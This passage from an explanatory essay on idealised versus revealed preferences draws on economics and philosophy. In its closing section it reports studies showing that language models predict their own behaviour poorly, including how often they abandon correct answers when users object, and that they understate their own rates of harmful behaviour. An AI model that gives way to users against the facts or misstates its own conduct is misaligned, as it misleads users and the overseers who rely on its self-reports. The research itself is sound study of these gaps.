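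Joseph Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises a further difficulty: the many ways of idealising a person can produce different preferences. One version of the smoker might talk to oncologists first and conclude that she should quit. Another might first talk to philosophers who praise living for the moment, then hear the same medical facts and still want to smoke. Both know everything relevant. Asking which of them is the real ideal self only repeats the question of how to idealise her, and asking the actual smoker to choose between the procedures relies on the unreflective judgement that idealising was meant to improve. Carlsmith suggests that at some point a person may have to decide what to value, because there is nothing left to discover.

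We could instead say that someone has an idealised preference only where all the reasonable procedures give the same answer. Almost any of them would have the smoker prefer the cheaper of two identical packets, but they may give different answers on whether she should smoke at all.

### Whether conscious endorsement wins

The smoker's second-order desire is conscious, but her craving may depend a good deal on processes she isn't aware of. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed about which side should take priority in such a conflict. Hanson emphasises motives that people hide even from themselves, such as a desire for status, and treats much of what they say about their aims as a flattering story. People think better of a smoker who regrets her habit than of one who doesn't, so she has a reason to feel regret whether or not she stops.

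Alexander sides with the wants that a person consciously endorses. One argument for this is that an unconscious "want" may be just a tendency that past rewards have strengthened. The smoker reaches for a cigarette after coffee out of habit, and that habit need not count as a rival set of goals that she has reason to satisfy.

Hanson's point is a good reason to distrust what the smoker says in front of others. We could test her sincerity by privately offering her a free pill that removes the craving. Taking it would show that her wish to quit wasn't just for show. But a sincere conscious wish can still be uninformed, or copied from what her parents thought respectable, so it isn't necessarily what she would want on reflection. We have no better reason to think her unconscious wants are. Favouring either her conscious or her unconscious wants is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong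 and Mindermann said behaviour cannot supply.

### Cake, fruit and the inner rational agent

Economists ran into a version of this problem when they found that people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant. In one experiment, students who had been given a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already owning a mug is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this which figure is the mistake.

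Many economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly, a method called *preference purification*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, recommend policies that make people better off "as judged by themselves". They imagine a cafeteria director who has to put something at the front and knows that customers tend to choose whatever she displays most prominently.

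Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a customer called Joe who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front, and in each case would pay a little extra for his choice. To serve Joe's purified preference, the director needs to know what he would choose with perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe "SuperReasoner" and give him the same feelings as the ordinary Joe.

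SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination and take whichever is in front without breaking any rule of reasoning. Even if rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking, which would reveal nothing about Joe.

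Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences that do not depend on context, but the shell of inattention and weak will distorts how they are expressed in choices. They object that no psychological theory supports this picture. Differences in attention explain why Joe takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, and calling one of these choices an error adds nothing to the explanation. A defender could identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking rather than fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and may mainly support the automatic kind, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete ranking of options by itself.

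They accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, we can safely assume that customers want to pay less, yet many fail to find the cheapest tariff. This case is easy because price ranks the options independently of anyone's state of mind, whereas nothing similar ranks cake and fruit.

### Correcting choices between gambles

Han Bleichrodt and colleagues developed one of the most precise methods of purification, which shows how much depends on deciding what counts as an error. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient from the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Infante and colleagues apply the method to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles.

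| Situation | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

Many people choose the safer option in situation 1 and the riskier one in situation 2. Expected utility theory, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, does not allow this combination. Situation 2 is situation 1 with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options, so people should choose the same option in both situations.

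Bleichrodt and colleagues would first fit a model in which people can overweight or underweight probabilities. The model can explain the choices if a drop from 100% to 99% matters more to people than a drop from 11% to 10%. The researchers would then replace the fitted weights with the actual probabilities and treat the resulting preferences as the patient's own.

Infante and colleagues question whether the patient made a mistake. Anyone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% probability will say that its probability is 1%, so the patient did not hold a false belief, even though she chose as if she did. They suggest that the doctor is *regularising* the patient's answers, which means making them consistent so that the doctor can use them. Similarly, an economist whose model allows each person only one home has to pick an address for someone with two. The doctor may have good reason to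 do this, as long as she does not claim to have found a preference hidden in the patient.

### Joe in front of the mirror

Daniel Hausman, who coined the term "preference purification", replied that it does not need an inner agent. Suppose that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can then conclude that he would prefer the fruit if he were free of rational flaws. We can draw this conclusion from evidence about the real Joe, without assuming that a second Joe inside him has already weighed everything up.

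*'On the Econ within'* (2016), by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, describes Joe in more detail. He cares about his health but also about small pleasures, and he thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having to eat fruit because he had brought too little money for cake. Hausman needs a reason to trust Joe's preference at the mirror over his preference at the counter. Asking Joe which preference is more truly his own may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

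This is a strong reply to the use of regret on its own. DesRoches offers further support for Hausman's side in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*. He supposes that Joe has a *value commitment* to his health, which motivates him, stays stable across situations and survives his own reflection. Joe can then choose a plan for eating over time and judge single meals against it. If he expects to be tempted, he could drink a litre of water before lunch to reduce his craving for cake. But he does better, in his own judgement both before and after lunch, if he sticks to the plan without the discomfort of drinking the water.

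DesRoches accepts that his account does not cover every choice. It doesn't show that fruit is the right choice on any particular day, since a plan for healthy eating may leave room for cake on Fridays. It also may not cover the smoker, who wishes she wanted to quit but is not yet committed to quitting.

The philosopher Lukas Beck defends purification by redefining rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes, whatever process produced them. For example, if a woman intends to stay healthy, and believes that she must choose the fruit to do so and that the choice is up to her, her attitudes conflict unless she also intends to choose the fruit. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. On his view, these preferences are a standard for judging her choices and need not exist in her mind.

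This answers the charge that purification relies on false psychology. It is harder to show that the standard gives a single answer. A person can restore coherence by choosing the fruit, by caring less about her health or, most sensibly, by realising that one slice of cake won't ruin her health. Beck acknowledges that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to her. The smoker's attitudes may not conflict at all, since wanting a cigarette is compatible with wishing one didn't want it. If they do conflict, the smoker could restore coherence by giving up the wish instead of the cigarettes.

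Nobody has these hypothetical preferences, so Beck must also explain why satisfying them would do Joe any good. He borrows Hausman and Michael McPherson's view that preferences are fallible evidence of welfare and do not constitute it. A doctor's opinion can be evidence about Joe's health even though it is not a state of Joe. In the same way, a coherent Joe's preferences could be evidence about what is good for the real Joe.

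### Desires that do not add up to a ranking

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, wants economists to judge each person's welfare by that person's own standards. She argues that they cannot do this by appealing to hidden preferences. If hidden preferences are real mental states, every inconsistent choice must be a case of weak will, in which someone acts against a judgement she has already made. That is implausible for most people who face the Allais gambles. If hidden preferences are only what a person would prefer in other circumstances, they may not be hers in the relevant sense. For example, a woman might have no wish to read if she already knew everything, but that is no reason to take away her books.

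Thoma proposes starting from the things a person wants for their own sake, such as good food, health and low prices. People often form an overall preference only when they have to choose, by weighing these desires. A preference formed this way can be mistaken by the person's own standards if, for example, she misread a label. Without such a mistake, different weightings may be equally reasonable.

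This supports a method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed. Economists first discard choices in which the person misunderstood her options. They then count one option as better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If Joe's choice between cake and fruit depends on the display, neither counts as better for him, so the director cannot choose the wrong display. Among the energy customers, the method discards the choices of those who misunderstood their tariffs, and the rest choose to pay less.

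The method yields suitably modest conclusions about Joe, but it works less well for the smoker. She chooses cigarettes day after day and understands the risks well enough, so the method implies that smoking is better for her. It leaves out her wish to want something else because none of her choices express it. Thoma could count this wish as one of the smoker's underlying desires, but would then need evidence beyond the smoker's choices.

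Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, extends the argument to people whose desires are vague. Suppose someone compares three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone choosing between three flats prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. In each pair, the flat she prefers is better in two respects out of three. Expected utility theory forbids this cycle, so if it is the right theory of rationality, she ought to give up at least one of these preferences. But neither the theory nor her desires determine which one. Purifiers argue that because she ought to have a precise ranking, economists can measure her welfare as if she had one. Thoma points out that this doesn't follow, because until she settles on a ranking, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her.

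Others draw the milder conclusion that true preferences can exist and still vary with context. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists should find out why a choice depends on its context before they correct it. Joe may want cake at a party and fruit at his desk because company makes the cake more enjoyable, in which case each choice is right in its context. If he takes the cake at his desk because it hid the fruit from view, correcting him is easier to justify. *The view from manywhere* sets welfare aside and asks whether a person can confront the different judgements she makes in different contexts. Doing so could help Joe plan his lunches, but it wouldn't tell the cafeteria director where to put the cake.

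### Values as predictions

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on AI alignment, takes a position between revealed preference and full idealisation. She argues that a claim about someone's real values should predict what that person would do in substantially different situations, for example if they had different information or expected other people to behave differently. If we say that the smoker values her health, we might predict that she would smoke less if her friends gave up, or after a scan of her lungs. If she would smoke just as much in every situation we can describe, the claim doesn't help us predict her behaviour.

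Taylor prefers this to extrapolated volition, which she considers impossible to compute. Knowing what the smoker would wish after centuries of reflection also doesn't help predict what she will do next month with slightly better information and an ordinary human brain. Taylor's standard is good for detecting empty claims about people's values. But an accurate model of the smoker might predict that she would cut down if her friends quit and smoke more if she lost her job. The model does not determine which situation brings out the preference that deserves weight.

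### When some motives count for more

Another compromise keeps actual choices but weights them by their likely motives. Silva-Leander and Seth (2017), in *Revealed preferences with plural motives*, build on Sen's view that a choice is a better guide to welfare when it comes from rational deliberation than from something like addiction. In their model, people have self-interested motives, which differ between individuals, and moral motives, which members of a group share, but an observer sees only what people choose.

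Suppose the observer thinks there is a probability *p* that self-interest favoured a proposal for any one person who supports it. If people's interests are independent, the probability that it favoured the proposal for all *n* supporters is:

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*

If *p* is .8, this comes to about .33 for five supporters and .01 for twenty. If at least one supporter's self-interest did not favour the proposal, the shared moral motive must have favoured it. Silva-Leander and Seth therefore give more weight to a choice that more people agree on. They add that only agreement among all possible people would make a moral motive certain.

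The result depends heavily on independence. If a million homeowners oppose new housing because each expects it to lower the value of her house, their number is no evidence of a moral motive. Silva-Leander and Seth say that independence reflects what the observer doesn't know, but an observer who doesn't know whether people share interests should be less confident than the formula implies.

They also mention that the model could describe one person over time. If she has a fixed true preference and occasional lapses that are independent of one another, the longer she keeps choosing the same thing, the more likely it is to be what she truly prefers. The smoker's lapses are not independent, because today's cigarettes help to cause tomorrow's craving. If the model were applied to her anyway, years of smoking would count as overwhelming evidence that she truly prefers to smoke.

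### What the smoker's behaviour counts for

People in this debate mostly disagree about whether smoking 20 cigarettes a day is evidence of what the smoker would ideally want, and about what would make the evidence better. Almost none of them think the smoker would ideally want to smoke that much.

| View | Status of behaviour | What would be informative about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Evidence, if she acts calmly and on good information | What she chooses after careful thought |
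| Brandt | Weak evidence until she has faced the facts vividly | Whether her desire fades as she does so |
| Railton | Evidence that improves with experience, as when Lonnie tries clear fluids and feels better | What people like her settle on after trying both |
| Smith | Weak evidence, because her desires may be incoherent | Whether people who reason well come to agree |
| Yudkowsky | Evidence for a model of her, which may predict that she would reject her own behaviour | Who she wishes she were |
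| Alexander | Evidence of habits, which her conscious values outrank | What she endorses |
| Hanson | Evidence of wants that she may not admit to | What she does when nobody will know |
| Infante and colleagues | Neither evidence nor part, where reasoning leaves the choice open | Whether any ranking exists to be found |
| Hausman and Beck | Evidence alongside beliefs, aims and regrets | Whether smoking conflicts with her other attitudes |
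| Thoma | Evidence if consistent; if not, a sign that there may be no answer | Whether she ever chooses differently, and why |
| Taylor | Partly constitutive, if we include what she would do elsewhere | How much she smokes when her circumstances change |
| Silva-Leander and Seth | Evidence whose weight depends on the likely motive | Whether craving or deliberation explains the choice |

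## Evidence from informed, active and reconsidered choices

Nobody can observe what a person would choose with full information and unlimited time to think, but some real choices come closer to this than others. A shopper may know a lot about the product, a new employee may have to make a decision that others leave to a default, and a student may get the chance to correct an earlier answer. Such choices often show that ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to idealised preferences. They are weaker evidence of what those preferences are, because researchers usually have to assume that people who choose well have the same tastes as everyone else.

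### When to distrust a choice

Beshears and colleagues describe five conditions under which people's choices are likely to depart from their normative preferences.

- People accept a default without deciding anything. At four companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months if they had to sign up. If the company enrolled them and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% took part.
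- The options are complicated. When two firms offered employees outside the plan a single ready-made saving rate and set of investments, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, although the offer did not reduce their other options.
- They have little experience of the consequences. Shoppers can learn from a bad purchase, but a middle-aged worker has no similar way to find out whether she is saving enough.
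- Somebody is selling to them. Funds that track the S&P 500 hold the same shares, yet some charge about ten times as much as others, and better service does not explain the difference.
- The costs and benefits come at different times, as they did for the worker who planned to save and then spent the money.

These conditions are reasons to be suspicious of a choice, but the choice may still be right for the person. Some people who prefer Pepsi in a blind taste test buy Coke, and enjoy it more when it comes from a Coke bottle. Beshears and colleagues suggest that this might not be a problem, whereas paying ten times as much for the same shares probably is.

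They then describe six ways to estimate normative preferences, none of which they consider sufficient alone.

| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Fit a model of both preferences and biases, then set the biases aside | Someone has to decide what counts as a bias |
| Active decisions | Make people choose, with no default | People may know too little to choose well |
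| Asymptotic choice | Look at what people do after long experience | Experience teaches little without feedback |
| Aggregated choices | Average the choices of many people | Errors may not cancel out |
| Self-reports | Ask people what they want | People may want to make a good impression |
| Informed choices | Give more weight to people with expertise | Experts may have different tastes or interests |

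Credit card fees are a good example of how experience can help show what people want. New account holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had accounts for at least four years. After paying a fee, a person is a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. If new customers were happy to pay $30 for the convenience of paying a bill late, we would not expect them to stop so quickly.

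Averaging works only if people err in both directions about equally. Suppose workers would ideally hold none of their employer's shares, because they would lose their jobs and savings together if it went bankrupt. If half hold none and the other half mistakenly put 40% of their savings into the shares, the average is 20% instead of zero, because no worker can hold a negative amount to offset the others' errors.

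Giving people a little information often doesn't change their choices. In one experiment, a two-page survey explained to employees that their employer would add money to whatever they saved. It did not lead those outside the savings plan to join, even though some were old enough to withdraw the money without penalty and so could not lose by joining. So when a short lesson has no effect, researchers can't conclude that people already knew what they wanted.

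### Making people decide

If workers stay out of a retirement plan because they keep putting off the paperwork, a deadline should get them to join. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had set such a deadline, though not as an experiment. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join. About 95% returned it, probably because it came in a packet with other forms that the law required. The company then switched to enrolment by phone, and anyone who didn't call stayed out.

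Carroll and colleagues compared people hired between January and July 1997, who had the form, with people hired in the same months of 1998, who had to call. After three months, 69% of the 1997 group had enrolled, against 41% of the 1998 group. The gap fell to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half years. The 1998 group took 30 months to reach the enrolment rate that the 1997 group had reached in three months.

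This is good evidence that many of the later employees were delaying rather than choosing not to save. The company made other changes in the same month, but Carroll and colleagues think these made the plan more attractive, which should have narrowed the gap. Employees with the form also believed that if they missed the deadline, they could not join until January. That might have hurried some of them, but it cannot explain a gap that lasted for years.

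The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless either. If it had, saving rates should have varied more among employees of similar age, pay and family status. But the rates employees chose under the deadline varied less than the other group's rates after 30 months.

It is less clear that 69% is the share who would ideally have joined. The two groups did converge, but employees who joined hardly ever stopped contributing, so someone who signed up on a whim would still be counted years later. The form may also have led employees to think the company expected them to join.

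Laibson (2010) gives one-year participation rates of about 50% when employees can join by ticking a box, 70% when they have to choose and 90% when the employer enrols them by default. He then asks which of these is the normative preference. No default has distorted the 70% figure, but this helps only if employees understand the decision. Carroll and colleagues argue that active decisions work best when people tend to procrastinate and differ widely in how much they should save. They recommend a default for choosing investments, which many employees know little about.

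Participation is also a weaker measure of saving than it seems. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Smaller than We Thought?* that employees often change jobs and withdraw much of their money when they leave. In an earlier summary of the same research, Laibson and Beshears (2024) estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Some employers also raise contributions automatically unless the employee objects, but only 39% of employees with this default got an increase on the first scheduled date.

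So the default brings almost everyone into the plan but has a much smaller effect on their long-run saving. Withdrawals are choices too, and they are as hard to interpret as the decision to join. An employee who empties her account when she changes jobs may never have wanted to save that much, or she may have given in to temptation when the money became available.

### Discarding suspect choices

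*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) sets out the method that Thoma's argument supported. The method excludes choices that the person misunderstood, then ranks one option above another only if she never picks the second when the first is available.

This rule cannot produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked an apple above a pear, a pear above a plum and a plum above an apple. Someone choosing from all three could not take the pear, because the apple was available. For the same reason, she could not take the plum or the apple. But she has to take something, so the three rankings cannot all hold. An economist can therefore use the rule even when the person's choices are inconsistent.

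The rule's usefulness depends on which choices the economist discards. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those in which a person misunderstood the options, perhaps because she missed something, forgot it or made a bad forecast. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody infers from this that they wanted to be hit. On this definition, the visitors misunderstood their options but chose sensibly given what they believed.

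Bernheim and Rangel also draw on neuroscience to argue that addictive drugs disrupt how the brain forecasts rewards when something reminds a person of the drug. They would give more weight to the choices an addict makes without such a reminder. This could change the method's result for the smoker who wishes she wanted to quit. If coffee sets off her craving, they could disregard the cigarettes she smokes with coffee and look at whether she buys a packet at other times. The result would then depend on a claim about her brain that they could not confirm from her choices.

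Even after the economist discards the suspect choices, much may remain undecided. If an employee understands the retirement plan but follows whatever default her employer sets, neither joining nor staying out counts as better for her, as with Joe's choice between cake and fruit.

We also cannot use the rule to decide whether a plan to save deserves more weight than the later decision to spend. Some economists trust the plan because the person made it away from temptation. Others say she can judge a pleasure properly only when it is in front of her. We could ask her which choice should count, but if she answers in advance, her answer is another choice made away from temptation, and we would again have to decide whether it should count.

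Bernheim and Rangel also doubt that we should follow the person's most frequent choice. A researcher can invent any number of slightly different situations, so there is no obvious way to count them. And if someone usually misunderstands a contract but understands it when she sees a diagram, the choice she makes with the diagram is the better guide, even though it is rarer.

### People whom the default does not sway

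In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020) try to infer the preferences of employees who follow the default. They start with people who choose the same option whatever the default is.

Suppose a company randomly assigns employees to one of two systems for joining a plan. When employees have to sign up, 40% join, and when the company enrols them by default, 90% take part. If nobody does the opposite of what the default encourages, 40% would join under either system, 10% would stay out under either, and the other 50% would follow the default. Among the half who don't follow the default, 80% (40 out of 50) want to be in the plan.

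If employees who follow the default have the same preferences as the rest, 80% of the whole workforce want to join. But the two groups may differ, as in the following invented figures, where half the employees are young and half are older.

| | Younger | Older | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join if they have to sign up | 15% | 65% | 40% |
| Take part if the company enrols them | 85% | 95% | 90% |
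| Choose the same under both systems | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Share of those consistent employees who want to join | 50% | 93% | 80% |

Older employees make up half of the workforce but 70% of the consistent choosers, so the 80% figure gives their preferences too much weight. If consistent choosers are typical of their age group, about 50% of younger employees and 93% of older ones want to join, or about 71% of the whole workforce.

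This correction works only if employees of the same age who do and do not follow the default have similar preferences. They may differ, because an impatient person may both put off the form and care less about retirement, and someone with only a slight preference for joining will be easier to sway than someone with a strong one. Without assuming similar preferences, the data show only that between 40% and 90% of employees want to be in the plan.

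A researcher could test the assumption by making the form much shorter for a random group of employees. Fewer of them should then follow the default. If the estimate based on consistent choosers also changed, the people who stopped following the default probably wanted something different from those who never followed it.

### What experts buy

The choices of some people, such as those with severe dementia, are suspect in every situation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people with sound judgement instead. Other economists have applied this idea to ordinary shoppers, substituting the choices of experts.

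In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied purchases of headache remedies. In one example, a pharmacy chain charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 of its own, in the same strength. The average shopper chose a national brand over a store brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

Many shoppers would stop paying extra for brand-name painkillers if they knew what pharmacists know, provided that pharmacists want the same things from a painkiller as other people. Bronnenberg and colleagues tested this assumption by accounting for differences in income and other characteristics. They also found that the share of spending on pantry staples, such as salt and sugar, that went to national brands was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who were not chefs. It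 is unlikely that both groups buy fewer national brands in their own fields for reasons unrelated to what they know.

Bronnenberg and colleagues concluded that misinformation explains a sizeable share of the premium people pay for branded health products, but much less of the premium for most food and drink. A general dislike of brands among experts would not obviously produce that difference.

This is some of the best evidence that a common choice rests on a mistake, partly because the products are so alike that there is little room for tastes to differ. The main doubt is that some people's headaches may improve more with the expensive tablets because they trust the brand and expect it to work better. Telling them what pharmacists know might save them money but also weaken this effect. What they would choose once informed would then be a poor guide to what suits them while they are uninformed.

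Sugary drinks are a harder case because people differ in how much they like them. In *Regressive Sin Taxes*, Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky (2019) compared households' purchases with their scores on a nutrition test and their answers about whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They estimated that the average American household would consume 31% to 37% fewer sugary drinks if it knew as much as dietitians and nutritionists and had perfect self-control.

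To separate knowledge from taste, Allcott and colleagues also asked people how much they liked sugary drinks and how much they cared about staying healthy, and adjusted the comparison for their answers. That removes the most obvious differences. But people who become nutritionists may care about health in ways that a short survey doesn't capture, and people who love sugary drinks may avoid learning about nutrition.

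To calculate what a person would drink with perfect self-control, the economists must also assume that her judgement in the survey should take priority over the one she makes when she chooses a drink. When she says in the survey that she drinks too much, she may be reporting a failure to do what she wants, or repeating what her doctor says. Many people would accept the economists' assumption, but Bernheim and Rangel left open how to resolve such conflicts between judgements made at different times.

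### Choices that people revise

Researchers can avoid comparing different people by showing someone her own choices and letting her change them. If she corrects a choice once she sees the problem, we have a reason to call it a mistake by her own standards.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants problems like the Allais gambles, where the usual pair of choices violates Leonard Savage's axiom that outcomes shared by both options should not affect the choice. The participants read an argument for the axiom and an argument against it, then chose again. A majority violated the axiom both before and after reading the arguments. Those who changed their minds did not, on balance, move towards the axiom.

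Pressure from the experimenters is unlikely to explain this, because participants had read a respectable case for each side. The result is evidence against treating every violation of the axiom as a slip people would correct if they noticed it. It also supports the doubts Infante and colleagues raised about correcting a patient's choices between gambles on her behalf.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) found much more revision in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first showed participants six axioms of choice, expressed as simple rules, and asked which ones they wanted their own decisions to follow. The answers mattered because the experimenters could use a selected rule to make a decision for the participant. Participants wanted to follow the axioms about 85% of the time. They then chose between lotteries, and the experimenters pointed out any choices that broke a rule they had selected.

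Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in roughly half of these conflicts, and gave up the rule much less often. In the remaining cases, they left the conflict unresolved.

Nielsen and Rehbeck included control rules that were the opposite of the axioms, in case participants thought the experimenters wanted them to select every rule and then obey it. Participants seldom selected these, so they were not just agreeing with whatever they were shown. They may still have felt some pressure at the later stage, since pointing out a conflict between a rule and their choices suggests that something needs fixing. But they were free to drop the rule, and most of those who changed something changed their choices.

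Differences in design help reconcile the two studies. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed the rules, and some of those rules, such as never choosing a lottery that is worse in every respect, are hard to object to. Slovic and Tversky used problems designed to make a single axiom unattractive, and supplied an argument for breaking it. People may therefore regard some violations as mistakes and stand by others.

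Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, applied the method to larger decisions. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them where their choices conflicted and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with all of the axioms except one about regret. If the students had only wanted to please the researchers by being consistent, they should have become more consistent with that axiom too, so this is some evidence that they were thinking about the choices themselves.

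People can make their choices consistent without having a firm view about which one was wrong. Someone who took the safer option in one Allais problem and the riskier option in the other can satisfy Savage's axiom by taking the safer option in both or the riskier option in both. If she firmly believes one of her original choices was wrong, her revision is informative. If she changes one at random to remove the conflict, any measure of her attitude to risk based on the revised choices will reflect that random change.

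### Acting on ideals outside the laboratory

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Poruz Khambatta and colleagues tested whether people are happier when recommendation systems follow their ideal preferences. Some systems recommended content based on what each person actually preferred, and others used what the person said they would ideally prefer. In an experiment with 6,488 participants, people clicked somewhat less often on the recommendations based on their ideals, but they felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more for the service.

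A company that judged its recommendations only by clicks would have chosen the wrong system, according to its own users. This shows that clicks and considered judgements can conflict, but it is weaker evidence about idealised preferences, because the participants only reported their ideals and did not have to become better informed first. Their satisfaction was also self-reported. Someone who has just said she would like to read more about science may feel good about a service that offers her science articles, whether or not she would keep reading them for a year.

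In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer studied what people did after reflecting on a moral question. They assigned 1,332 university students to learn about the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, with an optional video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

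The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, but stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

The receipts are valuable because they record ordinary purchases rather than self-reports. The comparison group makes it unlikely that students ate less meat just because they were taking a philosophy class. It is harder to tell why they changed. They may have found the arguments convincing, been upset by the video or noticed that their classmates disapproved.

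In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues had all the students read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, but showed only half of them a video with footage of factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the video and those who didn't. The reading and discussion therefore seem enough to change opinions, although meat purchases may have fallen further among students who saw the video.

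These studies show that a few hours of instruction can change what some people buy, but not that the students' idealised preference is to eat less meat. Students who read a case for vegetarianism had considered more than before, but they might have returned to their earlier choices if they had spent as long on the best reply. Most of the meat purchases also continued, and nobody knows how many of the students who made them had weighed the argument and rejected it.

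### What language models say and choose

Language models readily state preferences, and researchers can compare these with thousands of the models' choices. The comparison is useful only if a model's statements are about that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this by asking models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. In one, a model had to estimate how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated at just .04 with what they did.

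The correlation rose to .24 when Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact test questions, but it was .28 when they showed the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general". The models seem to have known something about how AI systems behave but little about how they themselves differ from other systems. When asked about harmful behaviour from a description, they also gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence about what it will do.

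The same problem affects asking models about their ideals. In *Investigating gaps between LLM psychology and desired psychology*, a small personal project, jackmastermind had two models complete a personality questionnaire as themselves, as they would want their future selves to answer, and as an ideal AI assistant would answer. One of them, Qwen 3 32B, described a desired future self that differed markedly from both its present self and the ideal assistant. jackmastermind calls the results tentative. The results only compare questionnaire answers, so they do not show that Qwen would make different choices if it could.

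Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' statements with their choices. They asked a model a general question in ten wordings to see how often it endorsed a principle, then checked how often its choices in specific scenarios followed that principle. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it 50%, the gap is 0.40. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

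Some of these gaps are not real conflicts. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model had to answer as Peter and choose which of two women he liked. A model could, without contradiction, answer that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman. In another case, the general question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The model then had to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", and had no neutral option.

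Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much neutral options affect the agreement between two rankings of models' values. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and ranked the values by how often each won. The second ranking came from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They calculated the agreement both when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" and when they could not.

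When the models had to choose a side every time, agreement between the rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about .2. Allowing neutral answers in the direct comparisons but not in the dilemmas raised it to about .7, and raised the correlation for other models too. Allowing neutral answers in both lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

A model forced to choose between two values it treats alike may pick one because of the wording, which adds noise to the ranking. Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers and left them out of the rankings, which removed many of these arbitrary choices and explains the rise. In the dilemmas, however, some models gave neutral answers so often that too few decisive choices remained for a reliable ranking.

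Even the relationship with capability depended on the method. Among the 16 models scored on a standard capability index, more capable models had closer agreement between their rankings when only the direct comparisons allowed neutral answers (correlation .58). When the models always had to choose a side, there was no clear relationship (−.20).

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away. A model may have a ranking that it fails to follow, or it may have no settled ranking of all 16 values. "Depends" is often a sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, and researchers who do not allow it will record a preference even if the model has none.

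## What common behaviour shows when better behaviour is rare

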